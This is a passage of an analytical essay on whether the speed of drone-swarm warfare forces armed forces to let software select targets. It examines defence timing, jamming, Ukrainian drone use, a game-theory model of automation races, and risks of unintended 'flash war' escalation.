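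But the person never saw most of the objects, and the software's own decision tree was cruder than the human one. The software labelled 18% of all non-hostile objects as hostile. That error rate may be tolerable in a system that only directs an operator's attention, but a weapon that fired based on those labels alone would attack nearly one in five harmless objects.

As with a swarm's task list, it also matters whether the operator has approved 20 particular drones or anything in the area that matches a target profile. Under the broader approval, the defence would fire at a matching twenty-first object that arrived later, even if no one had looked at it.

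Group approval is still too slow if the drones are detected late. When they are detected at 400 metres, the operator has about 3 seconds, but one decision about the whole group takes 8. Someone would have to make that decision before the drones appeared, or the defence would have to fire without it.

### Defending and attacking

Murray's claim that no human could keep up was about defence, not attacks on the ground, where there is often far more time. In the same interview he said that a decision involving another human life was "clearly in the human domain". He wanted to discuss whether a machine could make the initial decision about which defences to use, and in what order, against small uncrewed drones. Even that decision may put lives at risk, since the defenders could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, or wreckage could fall on people.

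Suppose an armed drone flies 6 kilometres to a target at 20 metres per second, which takes five minutes. If the target is a building or parked vehicle that people identified before launch, they may have had hours to study it. The attacker also chooses when to begin and can often let the drone circle or turn back if the operator is unsure, whereas defenders can't make an incoming swarm wait. Running out of time is also usually worse for defenders, because the drones may hit whatever they were protecting, while an attacker has generally missed an opportunity and may get another.

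This advantage is smaller when the drone has to find its own target, and such an attack can be as hurried as a defence. If the drone's camera gives a clear view of a vehicle only over the last 600 metres, the operator has 30 seconds to decide, unless the drone circles. Circling drains the battery and gives the enemy longer to shoot the drone down. The target may also drive away or, if it is a rocket launcher, fire before the operator decides.

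The attacker also needs more time, because the judgment is harder. An officer considering a strike on a vehicle in a street has to meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Eight seconds is already optimistic for labelling a dot on a radar screen, and it seems far too short for these judgments.

A long flight also makes an approval given at launch less reliable, because the information the officer relied on will be at least five minutes old when the drone arrives. A last check shortly before impact would help, but by then the drone is farthest from the operator and may be within range of enemy jammers.

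## The argument that speed requires machine control

An operator who can't judge every incoming drone in time can judge a few of them, approve an attack on the whole group, or let software choose. Some officers and engineers expect fast combat to leave only the last option, and not just for defenders. Their argument has four premises:

1. Opposing swarms will act faster than people can judge.
2. The slower side loses.
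3. Only software can keep pace.
4. Keeping pace requires automating the selection of targets, not just flight and coordination.

If all four premises are true, armed forces that want to win must let software select targets. But each premise is true of only some engagements, and the conclusion holds only for those where all four are true.

### Murray, Marks and the Pentagon's doctrine

At a 2021 conference on the law of future war, General Murray described a swarm of a hundred drones, some carrying weapons and others sensing, jamming or relaying orders. Asia Times reports that he asked whether people could pick out the ones to engage "and then make 100 individual engagement decisions". With the swarm three kilometres away, he said, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that he was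 contrasting this with his own career, in which a military lawyer had always stood at the map with the commander and had a say in each strike.

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University whose research several US military agencies have funded, expects even less time to react. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020) writes that the drones in two battling swarms "individually require reaction times in the milliseconds", and that people cannot react fast enough for one of them, let alone hundreds. Mind Matters' *Marks*, an article about his views, reports that he compares this to a gunfight in the Old West, where the slower gunslinger usually dies. Military strategists call the sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting the OODA loop, and Marks thinks the team that gets through it best will win.

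The most official version of this argument is in the US joint targeting doctrine, which covers how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg News reported on it in June. According to that report, which NDTV carried, a new chapter says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but the chapter looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

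The word "may" makes this a forecast rather than an order. The document also contains warnings: relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, and the military must avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a similar statement from the department.

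The reply and the doctrine are compatible, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official gave no assurance that the practice will last, and it is unclear how much it guarantees even now. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

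Murray's conclusion is the narrowest: he would let software fire on its own only at drones and missiles, and would keep a person in any decision to kill. Marks wants human supervision wherever it is possible and accepts full autonomy where it isn't. The doctrine's sentence about completely autonomous systems, at least as Bloomberg quotes it, includes neither Murray's limit nor Marks's.

### How fast a swarm battle would be

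Marks's millisecond timescale fits steering a drone better than choosing its target. At 30 metres per second, a drone moves three centimetres in a millisecond. Software has to make the quick corrections that keep it stable and away from its neighbours, and nobody suggests that people should make them. But two swarms that start a kilometre apart and fly towards each other at that speed take almost 17 seconds to meet, even if software picks their targets in the first few milliseconds.

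Murray's figures are more realistic, but they also assume fast drones. To cover three kilometres in 30 seconds, a drone must fly at 100 metres per second (360 km/h). At 30 metres per second, the flight takes 100 seconds, which is enough time for a short conversation around the map but far too little for a hundred separate decisions, which would take over 13 minutes at 8 seconds each. So his example depends more on the number of drones than on their speed.

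Proponents can answer that defenders rarely have the full distance in which to respond. Murray's imaginary swarm flew low and jammed American sensors to escape detection until the last moment. Late detection can leave too little time for even one judgment, as the time-budget arithmetic showed. Marks also considers faster weapons, such as a horde of supersonic missiles. At twice the speed of sound, a missile covers three kilometres in less than five seconds. People really are too slow in cases like these.

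### Fast mistakes

The comparison with a gunfight leaves out much of what makes speed dangerous. Each gunslinger knows who his opponent is, and the street is otherwise empty. In war, a force that fires first at the wrong object wastes a shot at best, and at worst kills civilians or its own soldiers. Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), a repost of an article from The Atlantic, describes a very fast system that identified objects correctly only 58% of the time. Software has improved since then, but that system's speed was useful to its owners only when it identified the object correctly.

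Coordination can make a mistake worse. The Straits Times describes Russian V2U attack drones that strike in a set order and watch one another, so that the second can take over if the first misses. A drone that loses sight of the one before it may attack out of turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that automated weapons could kill soldiers on their own side much faster than people would, which gives armed forces a reason of their own to keep a person in the chain as a fail-safe. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that opponents can also exploit a force's reliance on autonomy by corrupting its training data or feeding its sensors misleading inputs.

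Murray answers that people make mistakes too. The army used to test tank gunners with flash cards of friendly and enemy vehicles, and it considered a 19-year-old who got 80% right ready for a real gun. Algorithms in the army's experiments had reached about 98.8%. That is a fair objection to comparing software with a perfect human. However, recognizing a type of tank is only part of deciding whether to attack it, and Murray added that the algorithm "just makes a recommendation" to the gunner, so his figures support using software to advise people more than to replace them.

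Marks replies that the danger is a weapon failing to do what its designers intended, or doing more than that, rather than autonomy itself, so weapons need careful design and extensive testing. His own book shows how hard that would be for a swarm. He writes that a modest increase in a system's complexity can exponentially increase the number of situations it might face, and that there are "not a lot of wars available" for testing and tuning. He therefore favours weapons with narrow missions, whereas a large swarm that chooses among many kinds of target has a broad one.

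Proponents of machine control have a better reply when a defender is under attack, because waiting can also be a mistake. If drones are about to hit an ammunition store, a defence that wastes a third of its shots is better than one that fires too late. More error is tolerable when stray shots would only waste ammunition than when they might hit a friendly helicopter.

Even where deciding slowly would lose a battle, an attacker still has a duty to cancel an unlawful strike. Proponents of machine control would have to show that software can meet that duty, or that people can meet it in advance on the software's behalf. Murray said that such developments are "not something you want to be second or third in", but the fear of falling behind other armed forces doesn't settle what the law allows.

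### Deciding earlier

People can also decide before the fast part of an engagement begins. Marks himself describes a swarm with several autonomous modes, which a person switches from defensive to offensive or adjusts as if with a knob. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's requirements for defence against drones, described two arrangements in remarks quoted by The National Interest. A fast system can offer a solution for the operator to decide on, or it can "operate within a set of parameters" that people have decided beforehand.

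Proponents can reply that an officer who approves in advance an attack on anything matching a target profile decides earlier but decides less, because the software still selects the target. On this view, advance approval is what people would still do after accepting the speed argument, not a refutation of it.

That reply works when nobody could have identified the target beforehand, as with almost every incoming drone or a rocket launcher that drives out of a barn. It is much weaker for a bridge, a depot or a parked aircraft. So whether only software can keep pace depends largely on how far in advance people can identify the targets they will want to attack.

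### Saving time without automating selection

A commander may also be able to fight faster by automating everything except the choice of target. In the US Army's Project Convergence exercises of 2020, AI detected possible targets in satellite images and passed the data to artillery units. Breaking Defense reports that this took "tens of seconds", compared with "tens of minutes" for the traditional process, and that a person approved each order before it reached the guns. Much of the old delay evidently came from finding targets and passing messages, not from human approval.

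Ukrainian swarming systems save time in a similar way. With Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist, whose article The Straits Times reprinted, that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too rapid to stop with individual drones. This is one user's opinion, but it concerns the kind of fast attack that is supposed to require automatic target selection. The drones already waiting overhead seem to have made up for the time the operator spent choosing targets.

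*Drone Swarms Go to War* summarizes The Wall Street Journal's reporting on another system, from the company Swarmer. The operator marks targets in a scout drone's video and orders the strike, and the bombers coordinate which goes first and when. To limit enemy interference, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute. One Ukrainian unit has used the system more than 100 times despite this gap between orders, which suggests that victory doesn't always go to the side with the fastest decisions. The gap does weaken human control, since an order to abort might go out almost a minute late.

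None of this helps against Murray's hundred incoming drones. In that case the defenders have already automated detection and aiming, and the remaining slow step is choosing what to shoot at. Proponents are right that this choice must also be automatic if the defenders are to engage most of the drones, unless they can approve the whole group at once. But it doesn't follow that an attacking swarm must also be allowed to choose its targets automatically.

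### Automatic ship defences as a precedent

Navies accepted automatic target selection for this reason decades ago. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, protects a ship against incoming missiles at close range. Normally the crew identifies the threats and decides whether to fire, but if too many arrive at once, the crew can switch the gun to automatic. The larger Aegis system tracks targets and guides a warship's weapons, and its crew can choose how much it does on its own. Marks quotes a description of Aegis as "a dangerous dog kept on a tight leash" and a count of more than thirty countries with supervised autonomous defences. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, speed is a key reason for such systems, because they must detect, evaluate and answer a threat within seconds.

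The US Army adapted Phalanx for bases on land, in a system called C-RAM that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Murray said that it fires on a radar contact, stops if it detects a conflict in its radar picture, and resumes when the conflict clears. Asia Times credits it with more than 375 interceptions and no harm to friendly forces or bystanders, but doesn't name a source for the figure.

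All four premises hold for these weapons. Time is short, delay can be fatal, people are too slow, and choosing the target must also be fast. Automatic selection is also fairly safe here, because very few harmless things fly at a warship at the speed and on the course of a missile. A missile has nobody on board, the gun protects one small area, and the crew can switch it off. Even so, such defences make terrible errors. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British airmen.

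Sensors provide much less useful information for deciding whether to attack vehicles and people among civilians. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a kit whose software sorts objects into classes that include infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Recognizing a minivan does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. A person may not be able to tell either, but can ask for another look, consider what else is known about the street, or leave the vehicle alone.

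Suppose software that is right 98.8% of the time, the accuracy Murray gave, examines 1,000 vehicles in a town, ten of which are military, and that it is equally accurate on military and civilian vehicles. It would correctly select about ten military vehicles and mistakenly select about 12 of the 990 civilian ones, so more than half of its selections would be civilian. The same error rate would do far less harm near a warship in battle, where almost everything approaching at missile speed is a missile.

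Murray's own distinction between people and machines largely answers this objection. Marks responds that precise weapons can spare civilians, and compares them with the bombing of Dresden, which killed over 20,000 people. That is a good argument for accurate weapons, but it doesn't show that software should choose the targets, because a weapon can hit exactly what it aims at and still have aimed at the wrong vehicle. Automatic ship defences are strong evidence that speed can justify automatic target selection in close defence against uncrewed weapons, but very weak evidence that it can do so in other situations.

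### Jamming

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to automate even when there is plenty of time. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report, describes how a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the AI guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". Drones like his lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it if the pilot loses contact. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and said that a human must make any decision to strike.

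The technology has spread quickly since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, recalls a Slovak volunteer who served in a drone team in the winter of 2024–25 and came away disillusioned, partly because Russian jamming affected the drones so badly. According to Axe, AI guidance has since largely solved that problem. Small quadcopters began receiving it at scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, also says the purpose of greater autonomy is to avoid jamming.

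In most of these drones, the software takes over steering but does not choose the target. Litnarovych writes in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* that it is used mainly in the final several hundred metres of an attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes another use, in which a drone finds its position without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images. Neither use requires software to decide what to attack.

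The boundary is sometimes unclear. Mex says that if he marks a point during the approach, 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, the software adjusts to the car, so it partly determines what the drone hits. The US-designed Hornet drone can reportedly identify targets by itself, although Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that AI's precise role is very difficult to establish.

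Jamming leads to automatic target selection when it cuts the link before anyone has seen the target. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies a target on its own. He thought operators would still be necessary in the medium term. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

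Jamming can also be avoided without AI. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A pilot in another Ukrainian unit told Euromaidan Press that he expected more of them, and called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. The cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, and would presumably be awkward in a dense swarm. Still, a large force has responded to jamming mainly by protecting the pilot's link, so jamming can't be forcing armed forces to do without a pilot.

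### Too few people

The shortage of soldiers creates a separate pressure to automate. CSIS, an American think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers and found wide agreement that the army's central aim should be to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. Autonomous features also make drones easier to operate. A soldier can learn to use these features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand used to require many hours of practice. Demand for crews is enormous. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says that drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes and wants an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

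Taking soldiers out of danger does not in itself require autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines by remote control.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends moving people back from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and eventually "onto the loop rather than in it", where they would watch attacks and could stop them but would no longer approve each one. Its example is an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. The rescue of the two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. This supports only the move to remote control, because a crew at a remote station would not need rescuing from enemy territory. Taking away their power to approve attacks after that mainly saves labour.

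Swarms are meant to save that labour, but so far the saving looks modest. Swarmer's system has a crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator) and usually flies three drones, or one person per drone. The Economist reported that a single small drone needs up to six people, but that includes maintenance, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If the same Swarmer crew flew 25 drones, the largest group the company has tested successfully, there would be about one person for every eight drones.

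Most of the saving in personnel would come from automating flight and coordination, since the operator still picks the targets. But if 25 drones find targets faster than one operator can examine them, the operator will run short of time. The army can then add operators, attack fewer targets, or let software choose them. An army that bought the swarm because it had too few people will find it hard to add operators.

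### Which pressure is strongest in Ukraine

CSIS gives the most detailed hit rates. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats another figure, which an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024.

| Drones | Attacks that succeed | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap drones flown by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| The same, with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
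| Drones flown by hand, in 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed official, to Reuters |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | About 70–80% | CSIS, based on its interviews |

These are estimates by people who fly, buy or sell the drones, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. They also don't separate the causes of the improvement. CSIS lists four reasons attacks by hand-flown drones fail: pilots' mistakes, jamming, terrain that blocks the radio signal, and moving targets. Software that steers the last part of the flight helps with all four, so we can't credit the whole improvement to its resistance to jamming.

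Skilled pilots succeed two to five times as often as ordinary pilots, though both groups presumably face similar jamming. Unless the skilled pilots also get better drones or easier targets, a lack of skill probably explains a large share of the failures. The software would then be making up for a shortage of skilled pilots as well as for broken links. Higher hit rates also reduce the work, and CSIS found that units could often use one or two drones per target where they had needed eight or nine.

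The change is recent. AI-guided drones made up about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Axe's account of the spread of these drones is consistent with that goal but doesn't show whether the military met it.

Jamming seems to be the main reason for automating attacks on ground targets, followed closely by the shortage of skilled pilots. For swarms, the pilot shortage probably matters more than jamming, because the main purpose of linking drones is to let fewer people fly more of them, as in the Ukrainian unit with one pilot for five bombers.

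Speed matters in ground attacks too, mostly because of delays in the radio link. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a car travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Even a pilot with perfect reflexes would steer towards where the car used to be. After the pilot has chosen the car, onboard software removes the delay by steering the drone.

Speed drives automation most directly in air defence. Varenikova (2026), reporting for The New York Times, writes that Ukrainian interceptor drones have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, and that the system is meant to shorten the time needed to detect and track them. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch automatically as soon as radar detects an attack. Because a Shahed has nobody on board, such a launch would stay on the permitted side of Murray's line, provided the object on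 the radar is a Shahed.

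## Competition between armed forces and unintended escalation

Automatic target selection has a clear advantage in only a few kinds of engagement, mainly close defence against uncrewed weapons. A government may still adopt it more widely because it expects a rival to. In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events moved too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he worried that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" (quoted in Altmann and Sauer 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). If both sides automate target selection, their weapons could start a fight that neither government ordered.

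### Why a state might automate against its own wishes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or let software select targets. The numbers below are invented and show only how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
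|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval of their drone swarms' targets or to automate the decision, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by keeping human approval and 2 by automating. A therefore does better to automate whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by keeping human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to keep human approval don't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise and knows that the other would too.

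Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 2.5 instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged. If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by also keeping it and 2.5 by automating, so A has no reason to automate and mutual restraint becomes stable.

Mutual automation is still stable too, because a state that kept human approval against an automated rival would get 1 instead of 2. What A should do now depends on what it expects of B. If A thinks B will keep human approval with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

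- keeping human approval: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- automating: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Keeping human approval is better for A only if A thinks the probability that B will also keep it is more than two thirds. If A thinks B is as likely to automate as not, A will automate, even though it would prefer that neither did.

### Verification and the size of the advantage

When automating alone is worth 2.5, inspections could persuade both states not to automate by giving each enough confidence that the other has not. That confidence isn't enough when automating alone is worth 4, because state A would automate even if it were certain that state B had not.

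Inspections could still help in that case by exposing cheating sooner, if the rivalry lasts for years and B can respond. Suppose the states receive these payoffs every year, and A automates in secret. If B finds out after one year and automates for good, A gets 4 in the first year and 2 in each year after that. After two years A has 6, the same as if both had kept human approval, and from then on it is worse off. If B takes five years to find out, A stays ahead until the tenth year, which makes cheating much more attractive.

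Detection of cheating is likely to be slow. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside and could differ by a single checkbox in the software. No state would let a rival inspect that software, and a state that did could change it back within minutes. Altmann and Sauer suggest tamper-resistant recorders that store the sensor data and the operator's commands, so that a state suspected of an illegal attack could later produce the records. The recorders might deter cheating, but they would usually reveal it only after an attack.

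The size of the advantage from automating matters as much as verification. Automating would also create risks for the state that did it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that the same flaw could affect every weapon of one type, causing large numbers of them to attack their own side at once. Altmann and Sauer think a technological lead is unlikely to last in the long term, because autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and steal.

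Governments decide whether to automate targeting based on the advantage they expect, even if they overestimate it. If two states each believe that automating alone has a payoff of 4 when the actual payoff is 2.5, both will automate and end up with 2, although mutual restraint would have been stable. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate the advantage. Claims that speed leaves no choice but to automate may also lead both states to automate unnecessarily if officials apply them to every kind of attack.

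The model also treats automation as one decision, but armed forces can decide separately for each task. Automatic target selection might be worth 4 in defending a ship and 2.5 or less in attacking vehicles in a town. Rivals could then automate ship defence but not attacks in towns, provided each could tell which tasks the other had automated.

### The programs now under way

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems for all the American armed forces. A four-star officer will lead the command, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space.

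A one-page planning memo followed on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The planners were to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without new legislation.

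These documents show how urgently the Pentagon wants drones, but not that it wants software to choose their targets. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. Hegseth's reasons also had a lot to do with price. So the command is better evidence of a race to buy drones than of a race to remove human approval. Buying drones may make removing approval easier, though, because a force that owns thousands of drones that can coordinate could perhaps hand over target selection with a software update.

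Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms", but Tollast writes for RUSI that the British Army has only several hundred trained operators of tactical drones. He adds that Britain has been reluctant to buy drones for fear that they will soon be obsolete. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, describes the British program as part of a wider technological race, but reports that in a June trial with American and Australian forces, soldiers launched at most six drones at a time to search areas of Salisbury Plain.

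Much less is reliably known about Chinese military swarms. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that China, like the United States, plans to fill the Pacific with uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. Tollast cautions in his RUSI commentary that visions of drone swarms invading Taiwan are sometimes based on pre-programmed light shows. Zhejiang University's flight of ten drones through a bamboo forest is better evidence of Chinese skill at swarming, but it was a civilian experiment. None of this shows whether China would keep human approval for attacks.

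That uncertainty can drive competition. An American planner who can't tell how far China has automated may assume the worst, and a Chinese planner reading about the new American command may do the same. In the version of the model where restraint can work, each side needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint. But the programs don't prove that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, since all three countries have watched cheap drones succeed in Ukraine and would probably be buying them even without the rivalry.

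### How automated forces could start fighting by accident

The payoff of 2 for mutual automation assumes that two automated forces can face each other without starting a war by accident. Altmann and Sauer doubt this. Their scenario goes roughly like this:

1. In a severe political crisis, two states deploy autonomous swarms close to each other.
2. The software of one swarm detects a possible attack. It could be a sudden movement by the other swarm, a malfunction, or sunlight that looks like the flame of a rocket.
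3. The software has only a split second to respond, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. It takes evasive action or counterattacks.
4. The other swarm's software classifies this response as an attack and responds in turn.
5. The fighting spreads before a person on either side has worked out what is happening.

Both programs may have worked as their designers intended. Each side can test its own swarm, but Scharre notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither can test how the two swarms will interact. Publishing a swarm's rules might prevent misunderstandings, but it would also help an enemy trick the swarm into a harmful response, a tactic he calls "behavioral hacking".

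How quickly a clash between swarms could escalate depends on how fast their software reacts and how far the drones have to fly. If each swarm's software answers the other's move in half a second, the two programs could make 16 moves in the 8 seconds a person might need to judge one object. But a drone flying at 30 metres per second takes ten seconds to cross a gap of 300 metres, or five if the other swarm is flying towards it at the same speed. A supervisor with a working radio link might be able to stop the attack in ten seconds, but not in five. Distance between the swarms would therefore be a safeguard, but they may be close together in a crisis in a narrow strait or along a border.

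During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused one, and a training tape accidentally fed into a warning system caused another. People had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer fear that faster weapons would take that chance away. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

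No documented case matches the whole scenario, but part of it has happened between forces on the same side. In 2003, a day after an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, another Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot reasonably took this as an attack, given the previous day's events, and fired at the battery, destroying its radar but killing nobody. According to Scharre, people were in the loop when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in that war. Their presence didn't prevent the first mistakes, but he argues that it prevented a long series of them because the crews quickly regained control.

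### How far the flash-crash comparison holds

Computer programs that react to one another have already produced results nobody wanted. Altmann and Sauer recount how the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million over a few weeks in 2011. One of the sellers noticed before anyone bought the book.

The stock market is a more serious example. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10% within minutes. An official report blamed a program that completed a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and the high-speed trading algorithms that responded to it. Researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined, and that automated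 trading at least made the crash worse. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a military equivalent, a "flash war".

Armed forces resemble traders in some ways. Both hide their algorithms from competitors, gain from speed, and try to exploit the other side's automatic responses. Manipulation may have contributed to the crash, and in war the enemy would certainly try it.

A stock exchange, however, has an authority that can stop everyone at once. Its "circuit breakers" halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Altmann and Sauer say such halts kept the crash from getting worse, whereas Scharre describes circuit breakers as a measure that regulators pursued afterwards. Both could be right if regulators extended halts that already existed. On one day in August 2015, American exchanges triggered more than 1,000 halts. In war, as Scharre says, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".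 A swarm could have a built-in pause, but if only one side paused, the other could attack in the meantime. The two sides would therefore need to trust each other to pause, just as they would for mutual restraint in the model.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. Trading programs can place orders all day at little cost, while drones run out of battery power and explosives. Trading algorithms also interact constantly, so even a rare combination of events will eventually occur. Opposing swarms would meet much less often, but their designers would therefore have far less experience to help them correct mistakes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can make each other's behaviour worse faster than people can respond, but it is a poor guide to how often swarms would do so.

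### Wargames with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the risk of unintended escalation in a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, who led the study, described the game's design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally rapid escalation.

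In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended and couldn't manage. The players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal their determination. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. A real rival might not see the signal at all if the level of autonomy is only a software setting.

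The conflict escalated until people died, although the researchers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Losing only machines may therefore keep a crisis calmer at first, but that restraint may end once people are killed.

This is suggestive evidence at best. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. People also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players are more inclined to act than real leaders are. In their own games, AI models played two nuclear-armed states and avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on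 its own terms. Nuclear weapons were then used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of earlier experiments, so they don't claim to know the cause, but the contrast shows how much a game's setup can affect its outcome.

A more controlled experiment had a different result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same fictional crisis between nuclear powers. The groups differed only in what they knew about the rival's AI capabilities. In the first round, the players chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military action. The two groups' choices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and over 60% of the players in each group combined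 different kinds of response.

However, the game split only 29 people into two groups, so it was likely to detect only a large difference between them. The researchers also scripted the rival's escalation, so the game could not show whether automated forces would escalate by themselves. It tested whether knowing about a rival's AI changes how experienced people plan, which is a different question from RAND's. The two results are compatible, because machines might cause a clash that leaders then handle in the usual way.

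### Testing one swarm against another

Companies have begun to test swarms against other swarms. In September 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) described a demonstration of a defensive swarm called CARI at a US Army event. When a radar detected a hostile swarm, the software triggered a truck-mounted launcher, which released the defending drones. They formed a three-dimensional wall in front of the hostile swarm and reshaped the wall as the attackers moved or split up. The company said the wall remained effective when two drones temporarily lost contact.

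The drones launched and moved towards the other swarm automatically, but they could lock onto individual attackers only after an operator had switched them to another mode. A person therefore kept control of the interception through a group approval. In a crisis, the other side's software might classify the sudden launch as an attack.

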